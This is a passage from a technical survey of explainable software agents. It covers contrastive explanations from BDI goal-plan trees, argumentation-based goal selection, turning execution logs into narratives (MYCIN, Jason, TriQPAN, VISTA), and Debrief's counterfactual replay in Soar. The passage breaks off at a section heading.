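A valuing such as V: getShopCoffee < getKitchenCoffee expresses a preference without a reason. Winikoff and colleagues let the programmer supply the reasons by annotating each option with its effects. In their version of the scenario, kitchen coffee is bad and free, office coffee is good and free, and shop coffee is very good and expensive. The programmer also gives each option a distance and specifies which attributes matter most. If quality comes first, the program explains a trip to the shop by stating that the shop has the best coffee and that quality is the most important attribute. If other attributes can outweigh quality, it can also explain that the agent chose bad coffee because the kitchen was cheaper and closer.

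Their algorithm also has two kinds of factor that the contrastive version leaves out. One is preparatory, as in "I got my card in order to be able to use the machine later", and applies when a later action needs the result of an earlier one. The other reports a failed attempt. Suppose the agent sets out for Ann's office to get pod coffee, but she leaves for a meeting before it arrives, so it goes to the shop instead. It then explains that it had money, prefers good coffee to bad, and tried but failed to get pod coffee. Without this kind of factor, if a delivery robot tried the lift, failed, and then took the ramp, its explanation would make the ramp look like its first choice.

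### Removing what the foil shares

Winikoff treats a contrastive question as a filter. The agent still explains why it did *X*, but it omits whatever doesn't help to explain why it didn't do the foil, *F*. Let anc(*X*) be the set of goals above *X*, and let *c* be the lowest goal that is above both *X* and *F*. The rules then change as follows:

- The desire and condition rules look only at anc(*X*) \ anc(*F*), the goals above *X* that are not also above *F*. The condition on *X* itself stays.
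- The rejected-option and valuing rules look at the same goals plus *c*, because *c* is where the agent chose between the branch containing *X* and the branch containing *F*.
- The precondition rule looks only at *X* and ignores earlier actions.

Now someone asks, "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?" All three goals above `getOwnCard` are also above `getOthersCard`, so anc(*X*) \ anc(*F*) is empty, and *c* is `getStaffCard`. Two of the six factors remain:

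| Factor | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| B: ownCard | Kept | It is the precondition of the action itself |
| V: getOthersCard < getOwnCard | Kept | The agent made this choice at `getStaffCard`, which is *c* |
| D: getKitchenCoffee | Removed by the desire rule | A colleague's card would have served the same goal |
| B: staffCardAvailable | Removed by the condition rule | The condition belongs to `getKitchenCoffee`, which is above both actions |
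| B: ¬AnnInOffice | Removed by the rejected-option rule | The agent rejected the office at `getCoffee`, which is above *c* |
| V: getShopCoffee < getKitchenCoffee | Removed by the valuing rule | The agent passed over the shop at `getCoffee`, which is above *c* |

The agent now answers that it had its own card and preferred using it to using a colleague's.

How much the filter removes depends on where the foil is in the tree. If the question is "Why did you get your own card instead of going to the shop?", the filter keeps all six factors. The lowest goal above both actions is now `getCoffee`, at the top of the tree, so everything below it on the kitchen side counts as a difference. Two of the six factors, Ann's absence and the agent's preference for its own card, have no bearing on the choice between the kitchen and the shop. They remain because the rules filter by position in the tree and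 don't check whether a factor is relevant to the foil.

For `sone` goals the filter is more precise. For example, an agent that always considers the office first, then the shop, then the kitchen may end up in the kitchen because Ann is out and it has no money. The full answer includes both facts. If someone asks why it chose the kitchen instead of the shop, the answer includes only the lack of money, because the agent considers the shop only when Ann is out.

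Winikoff justifies ignoring the preconditions of earlier actions with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. Someone who asks "why *X* and not *F*?" implies that *X* was the first action they found unexpected, so the earlier ones need no explanation. That is reasonable in conversation but less so in debugging, where an action that looks odd may result from an earlier one that looked normal. A researcher who asks about the odd action will get an answer that leaves out the earlier one.

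### When nobody names the foil

If the questioner doesn't state the foil, the algorithm works out the contrastive answer for every valid foil and combines them:

E(*X*/?) = ⋃ E(*X*/*f*), for every *f* in vf(*X*)

Here E(*X*/*f*) is the set of factors that answers "why *X* instead of *f*?", and vf(*X*) is the set of valid foils. The algorithm therefore drops a factor only if every valid foil would remove it.

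Intuitively, a valid foil is an action that the agent didn't do but could have done instead of *X*. Checking this exactly would mean searching the agent's possible runs, so Winikoff uses a simpler test on the tree. The lowest goal above both actions must be a choice, and each action must be a possible first action in its branch.

By this test, getting the agent's own card has three valid foils: getting a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. The shop foil alone keeps all six factors, so the combined answer is no shorter than the full one. If the kitchen plan had put the walk before the card, only getting the colleague's card would have been a valid foil, and the same question would have had the two-factor answer.

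Going to the kitchen has no valid foil because the agent makes no choice at that step, so the formula returns an empty set. A usable program would have to give the full answer instead or explain that the plan left no alternative.

### How much shorter the answers are

To measure the saving, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees. Each had at least 20 nodes and at most five levels, with two to five children for every goal. The levels alternated between goals that require all their children and goals that require a choice among them. Each node below the top had a 50% chance of being an action, except at the maximum depth, where every node was an action. These settings roughly match a 22-node tree that Broekens and colleagues had built by hand.

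For each action in each tree, a program generated a run that included the action and gave the conditions truth values consistent with it. At a `one` goal, for example, the program randomly set whether the options that the agent did not choose were available. It then counted the factors in the full answer and in the contrastive answer for each valid foil. Once full answers exceeded ten factors, the median contrastive answer stayed about the same length, so the saving grew with the length of the full answer. Contrastive answers were also substantially shorter than full ones for two trees from the Intention Progression Competition, a contest for agent programs.

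This is probably partly because the full answer about an action late in a long run includes the preconditions of everything before it, while the contrastive answer drops all of these. The random trees may exaggerate this effect. Their actions have preconditions but no postconditions, so no action ever brings about what a later one needs, and the filter that shortened the answer about the coffee machine has nothing to remove. A hand-written tree of the same size would probably give shorter full answers.

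The test also measures only length, and a short answer can omit the factor the questioner was missing. When Winikoff showed people both kinds of answer, they did not consistently prefer the contrastive one.

### Why the agent adopted the goal

In the coffee tree, every explanation stops at `getCoffee`. None of the rules can explain why the agent went for coffee rather than doing something else. *An Argumentation-Based Approach for Explaining Goal Selection in Intelligent Agents* (Morveli-Espinoza, Tacla and Jasisnki, 2020) addresses this earlier decision, in which an agent commits to some of its possible goals. It uses formal argumentation, which represents arguments as points in a graph, draws an arrow wherever one argument attacks another, and then determines which arguments can be accepted together.

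Their example is a cleaning robot called BOB, which detects dirt on a square of floor and a fault in itself. BOB has 90 units of battery and two plans for each goal:

| Goal | Plan | Battery needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the square | Pick up the dirt | 70 |
| Clean the square | Mop | 60 |
| Be fixed | Go to the workshop | 30 |
| Be fixed | Have the mechanic come | 0 |

Plans can conflict in three ways. In a terminal conflict, carrying out both plans would lead to an inconsistency, so neither way of cleaning can be combined with a trip to the workshop. In a resource conflict, the two plans together need more of a resource than is available, as when picking up the dirt and going to the workshop would take 100 units of battery. In a superfluity conflict, one plan makes the other redundant, as mopping does with picking up the dirt.

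One goal attacks another only if every plan for the first conflicts with every plan for the second. Cleaning and being fixed don't attack each other, because the mechanic can come while BOB cleans. But the subgoal of being in the workshop conflicts with cleaning, mopping and picking up.

Each goal and subgoal also has a preference value between 0 and 1. Mopping has 0.8, cleaning and picking up have 0.75 each, and being fixed and being in the workshop have 0.6 each. BOB considers all 14 conflict-free sets of goals and adopts the one with the highest total. Cleaning, mopping and being fixed add up to 2.15. Replacing mopping with picking up would give 2.10.

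A program then turns the conflicts, the preferences and the result into beliefs, applies six fixed rules to them, and fills in a sentence template for each rule that fires. If someone asks why BOB did not adopt picking up, the program answers that picking up was redundant with mopping and less preferred, and that it did not belong to the set of goals with the highest utility. This partial explanation contains only the arguments that won. A complete explanation would add the losing argument, that BOB preferred picking up to being in the workshop.

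Sometimes the sentence about utility is the only one left, and it explains very little. Suppose the delivery robot has an urgent parcel with a preference value of 0.8. Delivering it would rule out two routine deliveries, which are compatible with each other and worth 0.5 each. Together the routine deliveries are worth 1.0, so the robot chooses them. If asked why it did not adopt the urgent delivery, the robot could only reply that this goal was not in the set that maximised utility. A researcher would want to know about the two routine deliveries and the totals, but the template has no place for either.

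*Argumentation-based Agents that Explain their Decisions* (Morveli-Espinoza, Possebom and Tacla, 2020) divides the adoption of a goal into four stages, following a model by Castelfranchi and Paglieri. The agent activates a goal, evaluates whether it can pursue it, chooses among the goals that remain, and checks that it has a plan it can carry out now. At each stage, the agent builds arguments from its beliefs, and the arguments that survive attack determine whether the goal moves to the next stage. The agent stores every change in a goal's status with the arguments behind it.

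They apply this to robots that search a disaster area and take seriously injured people to hospital and everyone else to a shelter. One patient has a broken arm. The break is some reason to think the injury is severe, but its location is some reason to think it isn't. The fracture is open, and the robot's rule that open fractures are severe has no exceptions, so the robot activates the goal of taking the patient to hospital. The partial explanation leaves out the argument that an arm injury might not be severe. A researcher would want the complete explanation, because it suggests that the robot might have sent a patient with a closed fracture to the shelter.

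In this model, arguments determine each goal's status, which gives its explanations a better claim to faithfulness than BOB's. BOB selects its goals by adding up numbers, and a program constructs the arguments afterwards. *Goal Reasoning and Explanations Generation in BDI-extended Agents*, a short later account by Morveli-Espinoza, Nieves and colleagues, reports proofs that arguments support every change in a goal's status and that the agent records how each goal reached its current status. The proofs apply to the formal model, so a researcher would still have to check that a given robot implements it correctly.

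Contrastive questions about goals have received less attention. Jasinski, Morveli-Espinoza and Tacla (2023), in *Towards Generating P-Contrastive Explanations for Goal Selection in Extended-BDI Agents*, propose a two-phase method but develop it only far enough to produce a set of beliefs. A later step would build the explanation from those beliefs.

### What the derivation takes for granted

The tree algorithm assumes that the tree describes how the agent decides. This is fairly safe if the agent's interpreter runs on that same tree, but it may be false if someone drew the tree from the documentation, and nothing in the rules would reveal the error. For example, the old-map robot's planner has no lift on its map. A developer who didn't know this might draw a tree with two options, the corridor and the lift, and put the condition "lift not broken" on the lift. The rejected-option rule would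 then produce the same false explanation that the robot already prints.

The choice of goal type can also make an explanation false. The BDI robot in the lobby chose the lift over the ramp only because of the order of its rules. If the developer makes the goal a `one`, the algorithm reports that the robot preferred the lift, although it had no such preference. If the developer makes it a `sone`, the algorithm reports only that the lift was working, which is accurate. For an interpreter that picks arbitrarily among the available plans, none of the five types is right, and `one` again reports a preference that doesn't exist. In *Ex-Plan*, a related method for explaining BDI agents, Davies and Esfandiari point out that the choice among applicable plans depends on the platform's selection function. They conclude that the platform has to record why it selected a plan, whether because of order,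 priority or another tie-breaker.

When the agent does have a preference, the derivation can't explain where it came from. In the coffee example, the algorithm infers preferences from the options the agent passed over, so "I preferred my own card" adds little to the fact that the agent took it. Annotations for quality, cost and distance are more informative, but a programmer writes them by hand and decides how much each one matters. BOB's preference values are also inputs. It mopped because mopping had a value of 0.8 and picking up had 0.75, and to learn why the values differ, a researcher would have to ask whoever chose them.

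The approach mostly cannot explain learned behaviour. If a trained neural network chooses among the options at a `one` goal, the algorithm will report a valuing regardless of what the network computed, and the valuing will contain no information beyond the choice. If an agent has no goals or plans in readable form, the algorithm has no tree to start from. Winikoff suggests that policy graphs, the method Montese describes for inferring intentions from observed behaviour, might extend the approach to such agents. The explanations would then depend on which behaviour was observed.

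## Turning execution logs into explanations

The tree algorithm depends on a record of the agent's run. An agent could simply print such a record, and MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, did something close to that. Its printouts were accurate but explained little.

### Accurate traces that explain little

Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes building GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. When MYCIN asked a question, the user could type WHY to see the rule that needed the answer and the goal that the rule served. Typing WHY again moved up one goal. MYCIN might ask, for example, whether a patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. By typing WHY repeatedly, the user could learn that the answer would help establish whether the patient was immunosuppressed, then whether the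 patient was taking steroids, and then which organism was causing the infection.

A trace of MYCIN's rules shows how they connect, but not why anyone should believe them. One rule forbids tetracycline for patients under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and can blacken the permanent teeth, but the rule doesn't mention this because MYCIN could prescribe correctly without it. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* describes the same gap in any program that explains itself by translating its code, or a trace of it, into English. The programmer needs to know why a step is reasonable while writing the program, but the program can run without that knowledge, so the code leaves it out.

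The trace also includes details that aren't part of the medical reasoning. MYCIN tried rules in numerical order, the order in which people had entered them, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because Rule 535 came before Rule 543. Some rules also included conditions to prevent silly questions. For example, a rule about alcoholic patients first checked that the patient was over 17, and a student could easily mistake that check for medical evidence.

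Clancey argues against writing the missing causes into the rules, because a program often can't confirm the intermediate steps of an infection and has to assume them. Instead, Clancey wrote a separate program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a standard story, in which an organism enters the body, travels, reproduces and causes symptoms. The program removed the conditions that only screened out questions or set the context. The rule linking alcoholism to one kind of meningitis became a statement that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs and weakens the patient's defences.

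The added causes make this a better lesson for a student, but they played no part in MYCIN's decision. MYCIN would have withheld tetracycline from a child even if the claim about teeth were false. That claim explains why somebody wrote the rule. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, no longer treats such justifications as objective proof that a rule is correct, since people can construct any number of them for or against it. Clancey recommends recording them as a design rationale, which explains what was wrong with the previous version. A researcher would want both the rationale and the trace, each clearly labeled.

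### One refusal at two levels

Developers have long used logs to find bugs. An "omniscient" debugger records a whole run so that a developer can step backwards and forwards through it without running the program again. The Whyline tool let programmers ask questions about a recorded run. Several researchers have adapted this idea to agents, with questions such as "why does it not believe this?" and "why did it do that?"

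Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, start with the same kind of log but want to serve designers and end users as well as developers. Their prototype explains agents written in the BDI language Jason. It works in three steps:

1. An extension to the Jason interpreter logs each percept, message, belief change, plan choice and action. The programmer doesn't have to add any logging statements to the agent.
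2. After the run, a second program fills in a sentence template for each event, which produces a narrative.
3. The user clicks on an event, and the program returns only the earlier events that have a causal link to it.

The narrative can be at the implementation level, which follows the workings of Jason, or at the design level, which uses general BDI terms such as goal and intention. A design-level event appears when particular implementation-level events have occurred in the right order. For example, "plan selected" followed by "intention created" becomes "new intention".

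Their example is a domestic robot that fetches beer for its owner until the owner reaches a daily limit. This is how a refusal looks at each level, in condensed form:

| Implementation level | Design level |
|---|---|
| Reasoning cycle 11 starts | |
| Message arrives from the owner: `has(owner,beer)` | |
| Goal created | Goal adopted from the owner |
| Plan options listed, with the condition `too_much(beer)` | Goal dropped, as no plan applies |
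| Plan selected; intention 59 created | New intention to handle the failure |
| Internal action assembles the text of the message | |
| Message sent to the owner | Message sent to the owner |
| Intention removed | |
| Goal removed as achieved | |

The design level is much quicker to read, but it omits the condition that led to the refusal. A reader has to find the reason in the plan's name or in the message to the owner. The plan is named `too_much_beer` in the design documents, which helps, but `p__3` in the prototype's output.

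The two levels also differ on how the episode ended. At the design level the robot could not achieve the goal, but the implementation narrative ends with the goal achieved, presumably because the plan for handling the failure ran to completion. Counting achieved goals in the log would therefore wrongly include this refusal as a successful beer delivery.

The robot's code also contains a slip that neither narrative makes obvious. The robot refuses only when the number of beers consumed exceeds the limit of ten, so it would serve an eleventh and then tell the owner that the Department of Health allows no more than ten. The implementation narrative shows the condition `too_much(beer)` but not the arithmetic behind it, so a developer would have to count the recorded beliefs about beers consumed.

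Yan and colleagues describe a third level, the domain level, but have not built it. At this level, the explanation for the refusal would be that the robot had checked the daily limit and could not satisfy the request. End users would understand this immediately, which makes the domain level the most useful one for them. However, someone who knows the domain would first have to list the events that matter, state which ones explain which, and match each to a pattern of design-level events. This work would have to be repeated for every new application, which may be why the level has not been built.

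### What counts as a causal link

Yan and colleagues deliberately leave causality undefined, so whoever builds a level decides which kinds of event can explain which others. At the design level, they explain an action by the intention behind it and the intention by its goal. They trace a failed goal to a failed intention and then to the failed action. At the implementation level, they use a simpler rule, explaining an event by the most recent goal created within the same intention.

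They also require the levels to agree. If one event explains another at the design level, the implementation-level events underneath must have the same link. Their own rules don't meet this requirement. The design-level rule explains an action by a new intention, which comes partly from a "plan selected" event, but the implementation-level rule gives only goals as explanations, though they present it as a simple example that others could improve.

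Two bugs planted in the robot show what the rule misses. In one, a developer has left out the instruction to open the fridge. Jason's console reports that the robot failed to achieve its goal and prints a long description of the current intention, but gives no reason for the failure. The narrative adds that the action `get(beer)` failed. It can't add that the fridge was closed, because the log doesn't cover the agent's surroundings, so the developer still has to work that out.

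The second bug produces no error message. After the supermarket delivers beer, the robot fails to record that the fridge is full and orders five more. The console shows only a second delivery. The narrative shows that the robot chose the plan that applies when no beer is available, so a developer can trace the bug directly to the missing belief.

Here, though, the narrative reveals the bug. If the developer clicked on the repeated order and asked for an explanation, the implementation rule would return only the goal of bringing the owner a beer. That answer is true, but the robot would have had the same goal if it had gone to the fridge. "Why didn't you fetch the beer?" would be a better question, but the prototype can't answer questions about actions the agent didn't take.

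### Explaining plans as they ran

A goal-plan tree lists each plan once, however often the agent runs it. That is a problem for a cleaning robot that checks one location after another, because the robot runs the same plan repeatedly with different beliefs. *AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues) therefore derives explanations from plan instances, which are copies of a plan with the details filled in and a time stamp for when the agent selected it.

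In the case study, the question is why the robot picked up garbage at time 2. The answer includes the beliefs that there was no garbage at time 1 and that there was garbage at time 2, which would contradict each other without the time stamps. It also includes the rejected plan for continuing when no garbage is present. The printed excerpt contains eight factors, several of them labels such as `ensure_pick_rec`, so for now the explanation is for developers.

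The Jason version of AgentSpeaX also does not invent a preference for the lift to explain the lobby robot's choice. Jason chooses the first plan whose condition holds, and the explainer follows this order, reporting the failed conditions of earlier plans. It reports a preference only if it has separate information about one. The general model lets plan order count as a preference, which would bring back the invented preference for the lift.

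The framework also lets agents question one another. An agent sends an `AskWhy` message naming an action and a time, suspends the intention that sent it, and resumes it when a `TellWhy` reply arrives. If the other agent did not perform that action at that time, the reply is empty.

Winikoff and colleagues maintain that missing information can make an explanation vaguer or longer but never false. This claim depends on an accurate trace and several assumptions, including that each action appears in only one plan instance. In the case study, they translated the robot's run into the explainer's format by hand. Their software could extract the information from Jason, but they had not finished the part that converts it. The case study therefore demonstrates only the step from trace to explanation working without manual help.

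### Logging every decision in the same form

In *Design Patterns for Explainable Agents (XAg)*, Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Davey (2024) make record-keeping part of how an agent makes decisions. They propose a design pattern, a reusable solution to a common software problem, called TriQPAN (trigger, query, process, action and notify). When something triggers a decision, the agent looks up the information it needs, processes it, acts, and sends a notification. The notification contains the trigger, the information retrieved, the criterion for choosing and the resulting action. A database called EventStoreDB stores all the notifications, and the notification from one decision can trigger the next.

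This design supports questions about more than one decision. A user can ask why an agent got coffee from the kitchen, but also where it went and in what order, or whether it always gets coffee within ten minutes of starting work. Queries can also run continuously. In a search-and-rescue demonstration, one such query prints a drone's destination and the reason for it whenever something happens, such as when the drone detects an object but ignores it because another is closer. The system can explain why an agent preferred one plan to another, but not yet why it preferred one goal to another.

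The coffee example shows how much depends on which part of the record the explanation uses. The basic answer to "why the kitchen?" lists ratings of 30% for the kitchen, 0% for the office and 0% for the shop. The full record also contains the formula, which multiplies scores for quality, cost and availability:

- kitchen: 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3
- office: 0.5 × 1 × 0 = 0

The office got zero because Ann was out. If she had been in, it would have scored 0.5, the highest score, but the basic answer doesn't show this. The record for the kitchen also includes its distance, which the formula ignores. A program that picked a plausible reason from the record could say the kitchen was chosen because it was nearby, and it would be wrong in the same way as the old-map robot.

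The way the record gets its criteria creates a similar risk. In the code that Rodriguez and colleagues print, one line stores the phrase "highest applicability" as the criterion, and the next line selects the plan with the highest rating without using that phrase. If a developer later changed the selection but forgot to update the phrase, every explanation would cite a criterion that the agent no longer used. TriQPAN requires a decision to depend only on its trigger and the information retrieved, so a researcher can rerun it and check that the same action results, but this check would not catch an outdated phrase.

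Keeping everything also makes the log hard to search. In *Explainable Agents (XAg) by Design*, Rodriguez and Thangarajah (2024) expect a large, long-running agent system to produce an enormous number of events, with the reasons for a decision possibly spread across a long series of seemingly unconnected ones. They call for specialised query languages to find those reasons. They also point out that developers often leave the meaning of beliefs implicit. A stored temperature may have no unit, and "HIGH" may have no agreed boundary, so readers can misunderstand even a complete record.

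### One component that decides and explains

The old-map robot gave a false explanation because its planner and its explanation program used different information. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design that would make such a mismatch less likely. All the system's information goes to a "Central Executive", which contains a BDI agent that makes the high-level decisions and an explainer that stores what it needs to answer questions. Other components may communicate directly only if the Central Executive receives the same information at the same time. The design confines machine learning to narrower jobs such as classifying images.

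Their example is a rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste, taking readings near steel drums. If an operator asks why it went to waypoint C instead of B, it can answer that its sensors detected an obstacle on the way to B and that it must avoid collisions. It could also show an image of the obstacle so the operator can check whether the rover's belief was correct.

An inspector might instead ask why the rover can't go to a waypoint that is too close to a drum. The explainer answers by having the agent do a "dry run", in which it evaluates the instruction and reports why it can't carry it out. It would also be useful to ask the old-map robot why it can't take the lift, because its planner would search for a route and find no lift on the map, regardless of what the belief store contained.

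Luckcuck and colleagues had not built any of this when they described it. The dry run would require changing the agent's reasoning cycle, and routing information to one place doesn't guarantee that the agent and the explainer use the same parts of it. The proposal is best read as a design requirement for others to test.

### An explainer outside the agent

VISTA, a toolkit for displaying what agents are doing, takes the opposite approach. Taylor, Knudsen and Holt, in *Explaining Agent Behavior*, extended it in 2006 to explain simulated fighter pilots built in Soar. A separate explanation agent observes the pilot's behaviour and reconstructs the situation from five sources of knowledge:

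| Source | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Behaviour trace | Data from the pilot as it flies |
| Design rationale | How the developers organised the pilot's goals, and why |
| Domain knowledge | Facts about aircraft and weapons, such as a missile's range |
| Display knowledge | What the user can currently see on the screen |
| Explanation knowledge | How to build and present an answer |

A user can click on an enemy aircraft to see its properties and the pilot's goals related to it. Clicking on a goal shows its purpose, the conditions that allowed it, and the alternatives, with the reasons the pilot isn't pursuing them. The user can only ask about the present moment, but can replay a log and pause it at any point.

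Debrief put the explainer inside the agent, which gave it direct access to the agent's reasoning but slowed the agent down and tied the explainer to one agent system. VISTA runs outside the agent, so it avoids the slowdown and can attach to different kinds of agent. Its second source also supplies the designer's rationale, which MYCIN lacked.

The drawback, which Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, is that VISTA explains decisions indirectly, through a description of the agent's design. If a developer changes the conditions under which the pilot intercepts an aircraft but doesn't update that description, VISTA will keep giving the old conditions as the explanation.

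The source of an explainer's information probably matters more than where the explainer runs. AgentSpeaX's explainer is also a separate program, but the agent is designed to report its beliefs, goals and plans during the run. VISTA has to fill more gaps from human-written documents.

### Evidence from users

With a working prototype, Yan and colleagues have shown that an interpreter can log an agent's decisions without extra work for the programmer, and that software can turn the log into readable sentences. They have not shown that these sentences help anyone understand the agent better. They planted the bugs themselves and knew which lines of the narrative to look at, and they had not yet tested the tool with users. The demonstrations of TriQPAN and AgentSpeaX did not involve users either.

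Taylor and colleagues ran a small study with six software testers and six engineers experienced in programming such agents. Participants watched recordings of a simulated pilot intercepting an enemy aircraft and judged its behaviour against a written description of how it should act. In one recording the pilot behaved correctly, in another it chose the wrong missile, and in the third it began the intercept too early. Half of each group used VISTA with explanations, and the other half used a reduced display.

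Most participants did well at spotting mistakes that were visible in how the aircraft flew. Mistakes were hard or impossible to notice when the pilot did the right thing, or nearly the right thing, for the wrong reason. Most participants with the explanation display detected mistakes more consistently. As a group, they also described the pilot's reasoning better and were more accurate about times and distances.

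Taylor and colleagues report these results in words, without figures, and tested only six people per display. The displays also differed in more than their explanations. Only the fuller one showed the enemy's range and bearing, the pilot's current goals and the mission's milestones. People may have been more accurate about distances simply because the range was on the screen. A third group, with the extra readouts but no explanations, would have helped separate the two effects.

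## Replaying a decision under changed conditions

A log can show what an agent believed when it made a choice, and a detailed log also shows which beliefs it looked up. Neither shows whether the agent would have chosen differently without a particular belief. Researchers can test this directly with counterfactual replay, which means running a past decision again with one thing changed. For example, if a researcher deletes the entry for the broken lift and replays the decision, the robot with the old map still takes the corridor, so its choice didn't depend on that entry.

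### How Debrief experimented on a simulated pilot

Debrief automated such experiments in 1994. Johnson, in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, describes how it worked with TacAir-Soar, a simulated fighter pilot built in Soar. In the example mission, the pilot patrols an area, detects an unknown aircraft, learns that it is hostile and shoots it down. Afterwards, a user can pick a line from Debrief's summary of the flight, such as "I started using my weapons", and ask why. Debrief works through these steps:

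1. During the flight, whenever the pilot applies an operator that a developer has marked as explainable, Debrief records the event. It also records every attribute of the situation that has changed since the last event it recorded.
2. When the user asks about an event, Debrief rebuilds the whole situation from the recorded changes.
3. It copies the situation into a separate workspace and disconnects the copy from the flight simulator, so that nothing the pilot does there can move an aircraft or fire a missile.
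4. It lets the pilot's own rules run in the copy and checks that they select the same operator again.
5. It removes one attribute and runs the rules again. If they now select a different operator, the attribute mattered. Debrief repeats this for the other attributes.

The check in step 4 is necessary because Debrief saves the changes only after the pilot has selected an operator, and by then the operator may already have altered the situation. If the original choice doesn't recur, Debrief recalls the preceding situation and looks for a mixture of the two situations that reproduces the choice. Without this check, the experiments in step 5 might examine a different decision.

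Debrief saves time by testing whole objects before their attributes. To explain the decision to use weapons, it ran two simulations to find that the enemy aircraft was relevant, then five to find which of its attributes were. The explanation cites earlier decisions and assessments, such as the pilot's choice of a path for the interception. If the user asks about one of these, such as the belief that the rules of engagement allowed an attack, Debrief finds the moment when the pilot acquired that belief and runs the same kind of test there. It then reports that the aircraft was known to be hostile, that the pilot had identified it electronically and that a surveillance aircraft had confirmed the identification.

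The experiments also find foils, the alternatives the pilot might have chosen, without anyone having to specify them. When removing an attribute makes the pilot choose something else, Debrief records that alternative and works out the conditions for it too. In the example, the pilot might have flown towards the enemy to reduce the distance. Winikoff's contrastive algorithm instead finds foils by their position in a goal-plan tree.

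More than 6,000 rules fire in a typical TacAir-Soar run, but Debrief stores only several hundred memories of it because it can regenerate the pilot's reasoning by running the rules again. This works only if the rules stay the same. If a developer edits them between the flight and the debriefing, the replay will explain what a pilot with the edited rules would have done, and the check in step 4 will detect this only if the pilot's choice has changed.

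### Why the pilot could not read its own rules

Debrief was part of the Soar agent, so it had to experiment to learn what the agent's rules depended on. Anyone can open those rules in a text editor, but they cannot be inspected from inside Soar. The agent can let a rule fire and see what happens, but it can't look up the rule's conditions. Johnson explains that this limit was deliberate, meant to reflect how hard people find it to observe their own memory at work.

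Debrief's answers mention features of the situation and leave out the individual rules. Johnson also saw an advantage in this, because it avoids the clutter that made MYCIN's rule traces hard to learn from. Such answers suit a pilot judging the agent's tactics, but a developer debugging the agent still has to find the faulty rule.

Debrief uses Soar's chunking to learn from its simulations. Each simulation produces a rule that associates a kind of situation with a decision, and when a similar situation comes up, the rule supplies the result without another simulation. Explanations therefore get faster with experience, but they also come to depend on old simulations, so a developer who changes the pilot's tactics has to delete what Debrief learned about the previous ones.

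US Naval Reserve fighter pilots tried Debrief during its development, when it could describe or explain 66 types of event. Johnson reports that the explanations were extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's performance. The evaluators often wanted to question the beliefs that Debrief cited, which is why it can explain beliefs as well as actions. Johnson gives no figures and describes no comparison group, so his account is better evidence of what the evaluators wanted to ask than of how much they learned.

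Soar now has a more direct tool, the *explain* command, which shows how the agent learned a particular rule. In one example from the documentation, a block-moving program has learned a 14-condition rule that summarises five earlier rule firings. The user can go through those firings one at a time and see what each condition matched, which rule supplied the matching element, and whether the element came from outside the substate. If the delivery robot had learned to prefer the lift after comparing two trips, a researcher could use this command to trace the preference back to that comparison. Soar doesn't record this information by default, though, so someone would have to switch recording on before the robot learned the rule.

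The information Soar records during learning also affects how well a rule carries over to new cases. Older versions kept only the values that had matched, such as the digits 0 and 7 in a subtraction. Newer versions also keep the reason they matched, for instance that the lower digit was larger than the upper one. *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of the Soar manual, reports that one arithmetic agent learned 1,263 rules under the old method and eight under the new one. A researcher reading one of the 1,263 rules would see which digits were present but not which other digits would have led to the same step.

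The older method could also leave out a preference that settled the choice. Its designers assumed that preferences between operators affected only the speed of the search, not whether the result was correct. Suppose a programmer gives the ramp the preference "worst", meaning that the robot should use it only when everything else has failed. A rule learned when the robot takes the ramp might recommend it without mentioning the other options. Soar can now trace back through the preferences that were necessary to select an operator and include what they depended on in the learned rule.

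The agent itself cannot access any of this. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, describes a "wall" between an agent's ordinary data and the architecture's data about that data. For example, Soar records which rule created an element of working memory, but only the architecture can use that record. The agent can learn about such things indirectly, by watching its own behaviour. A present-day successor to Debrief could use Soar's built-in episodic memory, which Johnson's version lacked, but it would still have to run experiments.

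### When either of two factors is enough

Replay by single removals has a serious weakness, which the robot with the heavy parcel shows. Its planner excludes the lift if the lift is broken, and also if the load is over 20 kg. The lift is marked as broken and the parcel weighs 25 kg. There are four possible runs:

| Lift marked as broken | Parcel over 20 kg | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Corridor (the original decision) |
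| No | Yes | Corridor |
| Yes | No | Corridor |
| No | No | Lift |

A program that removes one factor at a time will test only the second and third rows. The decision doesn't change in either, so the program will report that neither the broken lift nor the weight mattered, although the last row shows that both did.

Testing combinations solves this, but the number of tests grows quickly. Ten factors give 10 single removals, 45 pairs and 1,023 non-empty subsets in total, and 20 factors give more than a million subsets. Debrief tests whole objects first, which reduces the work when most objects are irrelevant but can make this error worse. If either of two enemy aircraft alone would have made the pilot use its weapons, removing the first does not change the decision, so Debrief never examines that aircraft's attributes.

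Another method needs fewer tests. Researchers remove the factors one after another without restoring the earlier ones, and put a factor back only if removing it changes the decision. Ten factors take ten tests. In the robot's case, a researcher might remove the broken lift first, see no change and leave it out. Removing the weight as well makes the robot take the lift, so the researcher puts the weight back and concludes that it explains the decision. Had the researcher started with the weight, the explanation would have been the broken lift. Either factor was sufficient for the decision, but two researchers who used different orders would disagree about the cause.

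A researcher can also start with none of the factors present and add them one at a time. This shows that either the broken lift or the weight is enough to send the robot down the corridor. The method fails on a robot that avoids the lift when at least two of three warnings are on. When all three are on, removing any one of them doesn't change the route, and neither does adding any one of them alone when all three are off. The researcher has to test pairs of warnings to find the rule.

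Even a complete set of replays doesn't show which facts the planner read. One planner might find that the lift is broken, exclude it and never read the parcel's weight, while another might read both the lift's condition and the weight. The four runs in the table give the same results for both planners, but the weight played no part in the first planner's original decision. A trace of what each planner read would distinguish them.

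### Removing things that cannot simply be removed

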